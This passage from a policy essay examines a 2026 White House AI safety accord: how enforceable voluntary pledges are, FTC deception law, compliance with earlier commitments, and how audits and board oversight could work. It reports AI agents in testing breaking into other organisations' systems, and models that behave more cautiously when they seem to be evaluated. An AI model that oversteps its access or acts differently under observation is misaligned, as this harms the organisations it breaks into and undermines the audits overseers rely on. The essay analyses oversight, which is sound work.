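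Fauchet also worries about different harms, and thinks job loss is the most pressing danger for most families. He cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Auditors could examine all of a company's controls and find nothing wrong while its products put people out of work, because a model that replaces an accountant is working as intended. Wider audits would largely address Wheeler's complaint, but they would not prevent these job losses.

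Others want AI development to slow down. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. The same issue covers the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Supporters of such a movement could accept that the accord's audits were thorough and still object, because companies that check their models carefully can go on building more powerful ones as fast as they like. Wheeler's thesis concerns who oversees the companies and how widely, and an agency could oversee them well at any speed of development.

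Jia was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing" and thought it crucial that the leading developers' intentions match the broader interest of the American public. The accord makes this worry more pressing, because its auditors will hold each company only to its own intentions. Jia and Wheeler would probably agree on that. But Jia's concern would ease if the companies proved to be public-spirited, while Wheeler's would remain, because their executives would still be setting the terms of their own oversight.

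Newsweek objected to relying on morality at all. According to a summary by the news site Newsroom America, *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), the magazine's commentary argued that AI is fundamentally unable to conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The remark about AI does not apply to the accord, because its promises come from people who run companies, who can understand a moral obligation whether or not their models can. The remark about boardrooms is more relevant, but it amounts to a prediction that the signatories will not keep their word. Wheeler's argument does not depend on that prediction, because even if a company with scrupulous directors hired its auditor on time, fixed every fault the auditor found and reported it all to the board, the public would still not know what the company had decided to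 leave unchecked.

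## What "morally binding" means and how earlier pledges fared

Four things can hold a company to a promise: its directors' conscience, concern for its reputation, private law and public law. Trump's phrase "morally binding" relies on conscience, because scrupulous directors would keep their word without anyone forcing them to. Concern for reputation can work if customers, staff or politicians would punish a breach. Under private law, someone who has a contract with the company or owns its shares can sue. Under public law, a government agency can take action.

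### What it would take for the accord to bind

A promise binds in conscience if the people who made it feel obliged to keep it. The accord's signatories would have to regard it as their own promise, and so would their successors, even though a new chief executive would not have made it. They would also need to know what counts as breaking it. An executive who promises to hire an auditor by 31 December can tell whether they have done so, but one who promises "robust" controls can nearly always sincerely believe that the controls are robust. It is also unclear whether the companies made their promise to Trump or to the public. The person who receives a promise can usually release the other side from it, so Trump could release the companies from a promise made to him, but nobody could release them from one made to the public.

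Reputation can enforce a pledge only if outsiders can see a breach and care about it. Huang seemed to have this kind of pressure in mind when he said at the White House, as Basu reports, "Safety is how trust is earned." But the accord lets companies keep their audit reports private, so most breaches would be hard to see. Amodei and Altman had made a promise earlier in September whose breach would be easier to see. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), they committed Anthropic and OpenAI to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to their work. An evaluator who was denied access would know at once that the company had broken its word, and could tell a journalist unless a confidentiality agreement prevented it.

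A contract normally requires that the parties intend to be legally bound, that each side gives something in return, and that the terms are definite enough for a court to apply. The accord probably fails on intention, since it is openly voluntary, and much of its wording is too loose for a judge to enforce. A company could fix both problems by repeating the promises in its contracts with customers. A bank that rents an AI agent could then require a yearly audit in its contract and sue if none took place. But if the same agent damaged a hospital's network, the hospital would have no contract to rely on.

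A company that sells shares to the public also must not mislead investors about anything important, and those who lose money because of a false statement can sue. This became relevant to Anthropic on 26 October, when it filed the registration document for its stock-market flotation. A company that falsely told investors an independent auditor had approved its controls would be in serious legal trouble. But registration documents consist largely of warnings, which protect the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who bought shares after reading that could hardly claim later that the company had failed to disclose the danger.

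Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. The objection is fair, but it is a complaint about securities law, which exists to protect investors. The filing also seems to promise little restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

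Anthropic also has a legal duty as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty covers much more than the accord does, but only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and directors have a great deal of discretion in how they strike the balance.

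The accord is neither a statute nor a regulation. The government has other ways to press AI companies, such as export controls and voluntary testing, but using them would not turn the accord's promises into law. Congress could make the promises law by enacting them. A signatory could also make them enforceable against itself, at least in California, where a 2025 law known as SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will judge and control the dangers of its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that copied the accord's promises into its framework would therefore give California something to enforce, but the accord does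 not ask any company to do this.

### When a broken promise is deception

An older law may already make voluntary AI pledges enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. On 25 July 2023, four days after seven AI companies made voluntary pledges at President Biden's White House, the law firm Kelley Drye used the Act to challenge the common view that nobody could enforce them. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that a company is free not to promise anything, but once it makes a promise to consumers, it can deceive them by failing to keep it.

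The FTC had already applied this reasoning to voluntary schemes. It had brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield or an earlier programme, both of which set rules for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own code. A second law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, took a similar but more cautious view in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), writing that breaking the pledges "could expose" the companies to FTC action.

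The legal test, as Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) summarises it, has three parts:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice.
2. This was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

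To meet the first part, the FTC could point to the executives who stood behind Trump on the driveway, and to Zuckerberg's remarks there about robust controls. Kelley Drye counts blog posts, terms of service and statements in a public forum as promises to consumers. A company could reply that it made its commitment to the president and never advertised it. That reply would be much weaker if the company had also described its "robust internal controls" on the page where it sells its chatbot.

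Vague wording causes the most trouble in the second part, because the FTC has to establish what a statement meant before it can show that the statement was misleading. If a company claims to follow Privacy Shield, an investigator can compare its conduct with the scheme's rules. There are no such rules for "robust" controls or for fixing problems "promptly". A court might treat such words as puffery, a boast like "the best coffee in town" that no sensible buyer takes as a statement of fact. Promises about the future are also hard to challenge, because a company that sincerely promised to set up a board committee and then failed to do so has broken its word but may never have said anything false. It would be in a worse position if it told customers that the committee existed.

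However, vagueness is not a complete defence. The FTC considers a statement's "net impression" on an ordinary person, including what it implies. Someone who hears that an independent auditor checks a company's AI controls may well conclude that an outsider has found the AI safe. If the auditor only confirmed that a weak filter worked as designed, that impression would be false even though the statement was literally true. This is probably the FTC's best argument against a signatory, but it is fairly untested because, as Kelley Drye admits, most of the agency's privacy cases have ended in settlements.

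The third part is somewhat easier for the FTC to show, because its long-standing policy presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to consumers. A company could try to rebut that presumption. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday might not switch if they learned that its maker had no board committee, though a hospital choosing an AI agent might. The people most at risk from a break-in may also not be customers.

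Even when a case is strong, the FTC has to be willing to bring it. The agency has acted against specific claims about AI products. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites the agency's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". But according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the agency has since been instructed to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to undo those that unduly burden AI innovation.

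The FTC is still interested in deception by AI companies, but its focus has shifted to a different kind. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they deliberately steer a model's answers away from what people reasonably expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that this could include steering done to comply with state AI laws. The proposal relies partly on implied promises. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the agency thinks companies have led consumers to expect the most accurate output their systems can produce. If an implied promise of accuracy is enough for a deception case, an express promise of safety controls should be too. States have almost identical powers under their own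 consumer laws, so a state attorney general could try this argument without waiting for the FTC.

An FTC win might not achieve much at first. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

### A hard case: "robust" controls and a break-in

Suppose a signatory advertises "robust internal controls" over its AI agents, and during a test one agent finds an open internet connection and breaks into a hospital's network. The company has clearly fallen short of the accord's clause on hacking, because it promised controls that would ensure this did not happen. It is less clear that the word "robust" was false, since strong controls can still fail in rare cases.

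The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) identifies the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in the summer as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and puts the number of escaped agents in the hundreds. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, according to *Who Can Say No?*, and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is roughly one in 35,000, which a defender could reasonably call robust. A critic could answer that a billion agent runs at the same rate would produce about 28,000 break-ins, although tests designed to push a model hard may not be a good guide to ordinary use. The critic could add that Anthropic found the incidents only when it went back to look. Its models had also reached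 the internet from another firm's testing environment, so a company in this position might argue that somebody else's controls had failed.

The FTC would mainly consider what the company knew and had done when it made its claim. If its engineers had tested the barrier thoroughly and the agent exploited a flaw nobody knew about, the claim was probably fair. In cases about stolen personal data, the agency has long accepted that a breach alone doesn't prove a company broke the law.

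The case would be much stronger if a tester had reported the open connection in January and managers had left it open while the company kept advertising robust controls. This is plausible, since OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

The hardest version, and the closest to Wheeler's objection, is one in which the company's controls worked well on everything they covered but had never covered the type of connection the agent used. The FTC would have to argue that "robust" implied reasonably complete coverage, and the company would answer that it had never promised to monitor everything. Either side could win, and the outcome would probably depend on what else the company had told its customers.

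The accord's audits could help either the FTC or the company. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) argued that the testing required by Biden's pledges would produce extensive records that the FTC could use as evidence. An auditor's warning about the open connection would hurt the company, but a clean report would help it show that its claim had a reasonable basis. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow audit, which is more likely to come back clean and less likely to produce unfavorable documents.

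### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

The text of Biden's pledges set no penalty for breaking them, so they are a useful test of what AI companies do when they have only given their word. Apple joined the original fifteen companies in July 2024. The pledges were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges, so every accord signatory except xAI is arguably still committed to them.

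The fullest study of compliance is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. The companies that later signed the accord mostly did better:

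| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Nvidia | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
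| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 35% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **83%** | **80%** | **77%** | **67%** | **50%** | **53%** |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it. The companies' average score of 23% for protecting them counts Palantir as having met every indicator. Elsewhere Wang and colleagues give 17%, which is the average if Palantir scores zero. Both are poor results. The score for marking AI-generated material is high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and received full marks anyway.

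Two of the indicators closely resemble promises in the accord. All five of the later signatories got credit for external red-teaming, which suggests they are willing to let outsiders test their models. Only one of the five, Google, got credit for empowering its trust and safety team, which deals with harmful uses of its products. To get credit, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. The accord's internal team has a different job, but it will also need resources and authority.

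The study measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Companies sometimes have a good reason not to disclose, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. The scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

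The two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores, and the pledges' vague wording was one of the main causes of disagreement. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree about a quarter of the time, an FTC lawyer would have trouble proving a breach. The study also could not show whether the pledges had changed anything, because companies got the same credit for practices they had adopted years before the pledges.

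### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next big set of promises came in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted together. Companies agreed to write safety frameworks that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explained what they would do if a model reached them. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), these commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In extreme cases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The accord has no promise that strong, though the companies in Seoul set their own thresholds.

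Twenty companies eventually signed, and by November 2025 twelve had published a framework, including all six of the accord's signatories. Stelling and colleagues, then at the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. The standard was deliberately demanding for such a young industry, but a company that adopted all the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

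Some of the weakest parts of the frameworks covered oversight inside the company, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The accord's internal team, outside auditor and board committee could help, because many frameworks lacked such arrangements. The best existing practices also scored highest in this area, at 75%, so the companies would not have to invent their own.

Like the study of Biden's pledges, this one assessed documents rather than conduct, and a company might do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a company doing less. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the report on test results that it had promised in its own framework. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for hacking ability that had appeared in a draft of the framework. The final version, released in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

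Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks of seven companies, including every accord signatory except Nvidia. Among existing commitments that changed in substance, about three-quarters became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That share excludes 173 commitments that the companies added, and counting those as changes lowers it to just under half. Meta's latest revision added 57 commitments and weakened or removed only 11.

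More troubling, readers often could not tell what had changed. On a strict reading, 64% of changes could not be identified from the company's own account of the revision, and weakenings were harder to spot than improvements. On a lenient reading, which gave companies credit for mentioning the general type of change, the figure was 30%. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version reduced this to an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention the change. xAI published no account of its revisions. Anthropic usually did better, publishing marked-up copies that showed every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

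Zhu does not accuse the companies of hiding anything, and some of the lost commitments may have been obsolete. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to do much of the classification and to check it, and no second person classified the changes independently. The checks produced somewhat different percentages but the same overall pattern. Competition may explain part of the drift. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow.

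### Practices that spread without a law

The same frameworks are also the best evidence in favor of voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*, when no law required one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, the Seoul summit turned the idea into an international promise, and within about two years twelve companies on three continents had published frameworks. California's legislators then acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had made such frameworks "an industry best practice". But they added, in the passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that reporting was too uneven to protect the public and that the state therefore had to make it compulsory.

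This history supports the accord's suggestion that its steps might one day become law. Voluntary frameworks gave legislators a working model to copy, and companies that already had one could not easily call the idea impractical. But legislators passed the law because some companies had not followed that example, so the success of the voluntary practice was also an argument for making it mandatory.

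Regular contact between companies may have helped too. The six highest scorers on Biden's pledges were the six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. The accord's regular meetings could have a similar effect on xAI and Nvidia, which were not members at the time of the study. But the forum's members were the largest and best-staffed developers, and they would probably have scored well without it.

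Nonnecke offers a legal reason to value voluntary promises. A court struck down a Maryland law that made websites publish information about political advertisements, because the requirement violated their right to free speech. AI companies could challenge a disclosure law on the same grounds, but those grounds don't apply to information they choose to publish. The accord makes little use of this advantage, although the companies could easily have promised to report on their progress. Anthropic already has a web page, last updated in July 2026, that explains how it is working towards its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend an earlier version of the page as a model for the industry.

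### What the record suggests about the accord

On this record, the six companies will probably take the steps that are easy to recognise, such as hiring an auditor and appointing a board committee. All six published a safety framework after Seoul, and the five that made Biden's pledges all let outsiders test their models. The quality will probably vary widely, as it did among the frameworks. The promise to give an internal team real power is the least certain to be kept, because only one of the five could show that it had done something similar.

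The record of compliance with earlier pledges is a poor guide to whether the accord will prevent another break-in, because neither study measured accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest in both, but their models still broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Their scores may just reflect openness, which would also explain why the public knows about their break-ins. They also build some of the most capable agents, which have more opportunity to do damage.

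The companies made their earlier promises to governments that were openly preparing regulation, and some may have complied in the hope of influencing it or making it unnecessary. That motive may be weaker now because Trump prefers self-policing. But six companies are easier to watch than sixteen or twenty, and the summer's hacking has given journalists and legislators a reason to watch them.

Researchers will also find it harder to score the accord than the earlier promises, because it does not require the companies to publish reports or frameworks.

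## Whether a company's chosen auditor and board can check it

Without published reports to study, outsiders will have to rely on the auditors and directors who can look inside the companies.

### An audit from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented company, sells AI agents that do office work. Of the 40 controls it has written, 15 block requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, 15 protect the model's weights from theft, and 10 monitor and limit what the agents do on the internet. Larkfield hires an outside firm to check the controls, as the accord calls for.

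Larkfield and the auditor first agree on the scope in a contract. The audit will cover the 40 controls on the model that customers use, from January to March. It will leave out a newer model that Larkfield's staff are still testing. The auditor may suggest including it, but Larkfield can refuse and, if the auditor insists, hire another auditor.

Under the accord, the auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended", so the criteria are Larkfield's own descriptions of its controls. In one of them, Larkfield states that staff will review every security alert within 24 hours. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, but the auditor only has to find out whether staff meet the deadline.

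The auditor then asks for evidence, such as logs, test results and interviews with engineers. Larkfield can open its systems or hand over summaries prepared by its lawyers. It also decided long ago which records to keep, so the auditor can't examine logs the company didn't save. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues about a bill in Congress that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

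Testing usually means checking a sample. If Larkfield's monitors raised 9,000 alerts in three months, the auditor might pick 60 at random and check how quickly somebody looked at each. If Larkfield chose the sample, it could pick alerts it had handled well. By the end, the auditor has found that 38 of the 40 controls work. One of the other two failed because staff missed the 24-hour deadline over a holiday weekend, and the other failed because a former employee could still access the model's weights.

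The auditor turns these findings into an opinion. BusinessWorld's *What boards should demand from AI* describes such an opinion as a qualified and independent party's conclusion that a system "meets a defined standard". Larkfield's managers see a draft and can argue with it, which is often useful because they may spot mistakes, but they can also press for gentler wording. Here they fix both faults, and the auditor gives a favourable opinion.

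Larkfield's board committee receives the full report, but the public gets only one sentence on the company's website, saying that an independent auditor has found its controls effective. The sentence does not mention the newer model or who wrote the criteria.

In May, one of Larkfield's agents finds a supplier's password in a shared document and uses it to log in to the supplier's payroll system. None of the 40 controls covers passwords that agents find. The controls on internet use all worked, because Larkfield allowed its agents to visit the supplier's website. The auditor's opinion is still accurate. The 95% pass rate measured how well Larkfield did what it had set out to do, not how much of the danger it had covered.

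### Independence and authority

A more independent auditor would have reached the same opinion. Independence means having no ties that might bias the auditor's judgement, such as a consulting contract with the company, whereas authority is the power to decide what to examine and which standard to apply. A food inspector with no ties to a restaurant is independent, but has little authority if the owner decides which fridges the inspector may open.

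People who audit technology companies have mostly criticised the accord over independence. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discloses that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. She objects that the accord sets no qualifications for assessors and no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm could, for example, assess controls it had helped to design. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, and other professionals to review their work.

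In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, also asks for rules, partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. Established firms would probably gain from such rules, but the worry is reasonable, because Larkfield would be tempted to choose a firm that offers to audit it in two weeks over one that wants three months.

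Desai also wants reports to list what the audit did not cover. Larkfield's customers would then have learned that nobody had checked the newer model, but the auditor still could not have added that model to the audit.

In September, Amodei offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and let them publish their findings, which goes further than the accord. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that some specialists feared for the evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that people who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an auditor who keeps a distance from the staff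 will probably learn less from them.

Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what the evaluators publish, though it could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Chiodo thought this right defeated the purpose. That goes too far, because publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. But "proprietary" could describe almost anything about a model, so how much the evaluators can publish depends heavily on who settles disputes over what counts as proprietary.

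### How financial auditing differs

American public companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, but they don't write the standards. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by a Commerce Department agency, describes the bodies that do. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, sets the rules for companies' financial reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing those reports. It also registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, oversees both boards. The company still has primary responsibility for its own financial statements, according to the SEC's *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers*.

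Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. According to the PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, the Act relied on both stronger audit committees on company boards and a new independent body to oversee auditors. The accord has a version of the committees but no equivalent of the oversight body.

The closest financial equivalent of an accord audit is the yearly audit of internal controls over financial reporting, which the law requires of larger public companies. The controls are the company's own, like Larkfield's, but the SEC requires companies to judge them against a recognised framework. Most use one written by a committee of private accounting and finance associations. The auditor can therefore report that a necessary control is missing, as well as any existing control that doesn't work.

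| Part of the system | Financial audit of an American public company | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment of the auditor | The company, through a board committee | The company |
| Criteria | Outside bodies, under SEC oversight | The company's own intentions |
| Rules for auditors' work | PCAOB | None |
| Inspection of auditors | PCAOB | None |
| Readers of the opinion | Investors and the public | The board committee |
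| Penalties for a false report | Fines, bans and, for executives who wilfully certify one, prison | None, though laws on deception may apply |

NTIA considers the financial system "relatively effective", but it has well-known faults. Enron's outside auditor did not stop its accounting fraud. A critique in Corporate Crime Reporter (2018) argues that auditors see a company's managers, rather than the public, as their client, and that board committees too often let managers hire and supervise the auditor. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, reviews proposals for a regulator, stock exchange or insurer to assign auditors instead. This would make auditors more independent, but an assigned auditor using Larkfield's 40 controls as the criteria would still have missed the password.

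Outside standards can also encourage box-ticking. The PCAOB's *Audit Regulations 2025 & Beyond* criticises the PCAOB's own habit of judging an audit by whether the auditor followed the right process, regardless of whether the opinion was reliable. The rules also need regular revision. In May 2026 the PCAOB was revising its quality-control rules for audit firms months before they were due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

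Financial auditors can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, and accountants broadly agree on what counts as money. AI auditors have no comparable source to confirm how dangerous a model is, and Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit. An AI version of the PCAOB could register auditors and police their conflicts of interest straight away, but writing good criteria would take it longer.

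### The same company under an outside standard

Suppose an outside body had published 50 requirements for companies that sell AI agents, and Larkfield's 40 controls matched 40 of them. One of the other ten requires companies to stop agents from using passwords that nobody gave them. The auditor would find 38 working controls, two faulty ones and ten gaps, so Larkfield would score 76% instead of 95%. More importantly, the auditor would report the password problem before May. Larkfield's directors might still do nothing about it, but they could no longer believe that the company had covered everything.

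This improvement would be much smaller if Larkfield still controlled the scope of the audit. The agent that found the password might have been running on the newer model, which Larkfield had left out. A good standard would therefore also set a minimum scope, such as every model that can reach the internet, including those in testing.

Outside bodies also overlook things. If this one had written its list before anybody had seen an agent use a stray password, Larkfield could have passed and still had the break-in. But the body could then add the missing requirement for every company at once, whereas the accord lets each company decide what to learn from a rival's accident. Companies might also meet the list's requirements and stop looking for other problems. Larkfield's engineers know their agents better than any committee, so the standard should also require them to search for new dangers.

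Such a body may come from the industry itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before their release. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. An AI body without such a supervisor would be independent of Larkfield but not of the industry, and its members could agree to leave a control off the list if they all found it expensive.

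### What research says about auditing AI developers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent study of how to check a developer from the inside. An internal audit team examines a company's controls and decisions on behalf of its board. Schuett had earlier argued that such teams could catch organisational risks that tests of a model miss, and Gomez and colleagues work out the practical choices in setting one up. They draw on auditing standards and experience in other industries, so their study is better evidence of which arrangements are workable than of which ones prevent accidents.

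They divide audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards such as filters withstand attack | Fast | High |
| System | Security, access limits, monitoring and the response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions about risk, and whether warnings reach them | Slowly | Low |

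No level is enough alone. A test of the model may show that its filters work well, but filters don't stop a thief from copying the weights. An audit of the surrounding systems can show whether the company would notice an attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. Good governance on paper can hide bad practice. Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017, had risk lists and incident-handling policies before the attack, but had not fixed known weaknesses that the hackers used.

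The accord's audit clause mostly covers the system level. It does not require the auditor to test the model or examine how executives respond to warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House has since described the auditors' job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". That could include all three levels, depending on what the companies write into the contracts.

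In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on AI developers consisted mostly of security certificates and tests of particular abilities and safeguards. They saw little evidence that outsiders were checking how the companies were governed or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The checks also largely left out companies' internal use of powerful models before release. Seven months later OpenAI disclosed a break-in that had begun during testing.

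#### Who does the checking and what they can see

Employees who audit their own company know its systems and can examine its secrets without disclosing them, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself fairly. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology and may hope to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company reports to the board and brings in outside specialists where needed.

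That executive's team should be separate from the product and safety teams. The accord is weaker here because its internal team could repair a control and then judge its own repair. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before staff audit controls they recently helped design.

The most useful evidence is often the most dangerous to share. A spy would learn little from an organisation chart but could learn a great deal from a model's code and logs. Companies can limit the danger by giving auditors different levels of access, making them work in a secure room, or setting time limits. They can also withhold the evidence and answer questions about it instead. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly by relying on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions, rather than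 by inspecting the evidence. Such a review can expose weak reasoning but could easily miss a false answer.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because nobody else can properly check that role. By that standard, an accounting firm would need to hire many AI specialists to audit a frontier developer.

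#### How often to check

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so three new models could appear between yearly audits. They think a yearly audit suits governance, which changes slowly, but suggest checks every three or six months for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. These checks would take a lot of staff time, but Desai describes a new service that already offers them quarterly, combining a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents. The accord's auditors have no such schedule. Stan notes that the companies have agreed when to hire auditors but not when the auditors must finish, so a company could replace a model before the auditor reported on it.

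#### When the model can tell who is asking

AI models can behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them, a problem that accountants don't face when they audit a ledger. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be setting them. When the person seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

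A model could therefore behave better for an auditor than for a customer. Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't detect that they're being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that looking at random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since auditors can use a sample of ordinary use to check whether a test was realistic, but they can only find out safely what a model would do in a new situation by testing it.

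### What a board committee can do

The accord's board committee is responsible for acting on the auditor's findings, but the companies have since promised only to "aim" for such a committee to meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance.

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, they must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to sue its directors over a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked about the safety of its models could face a similar lawsuit after a disaster.

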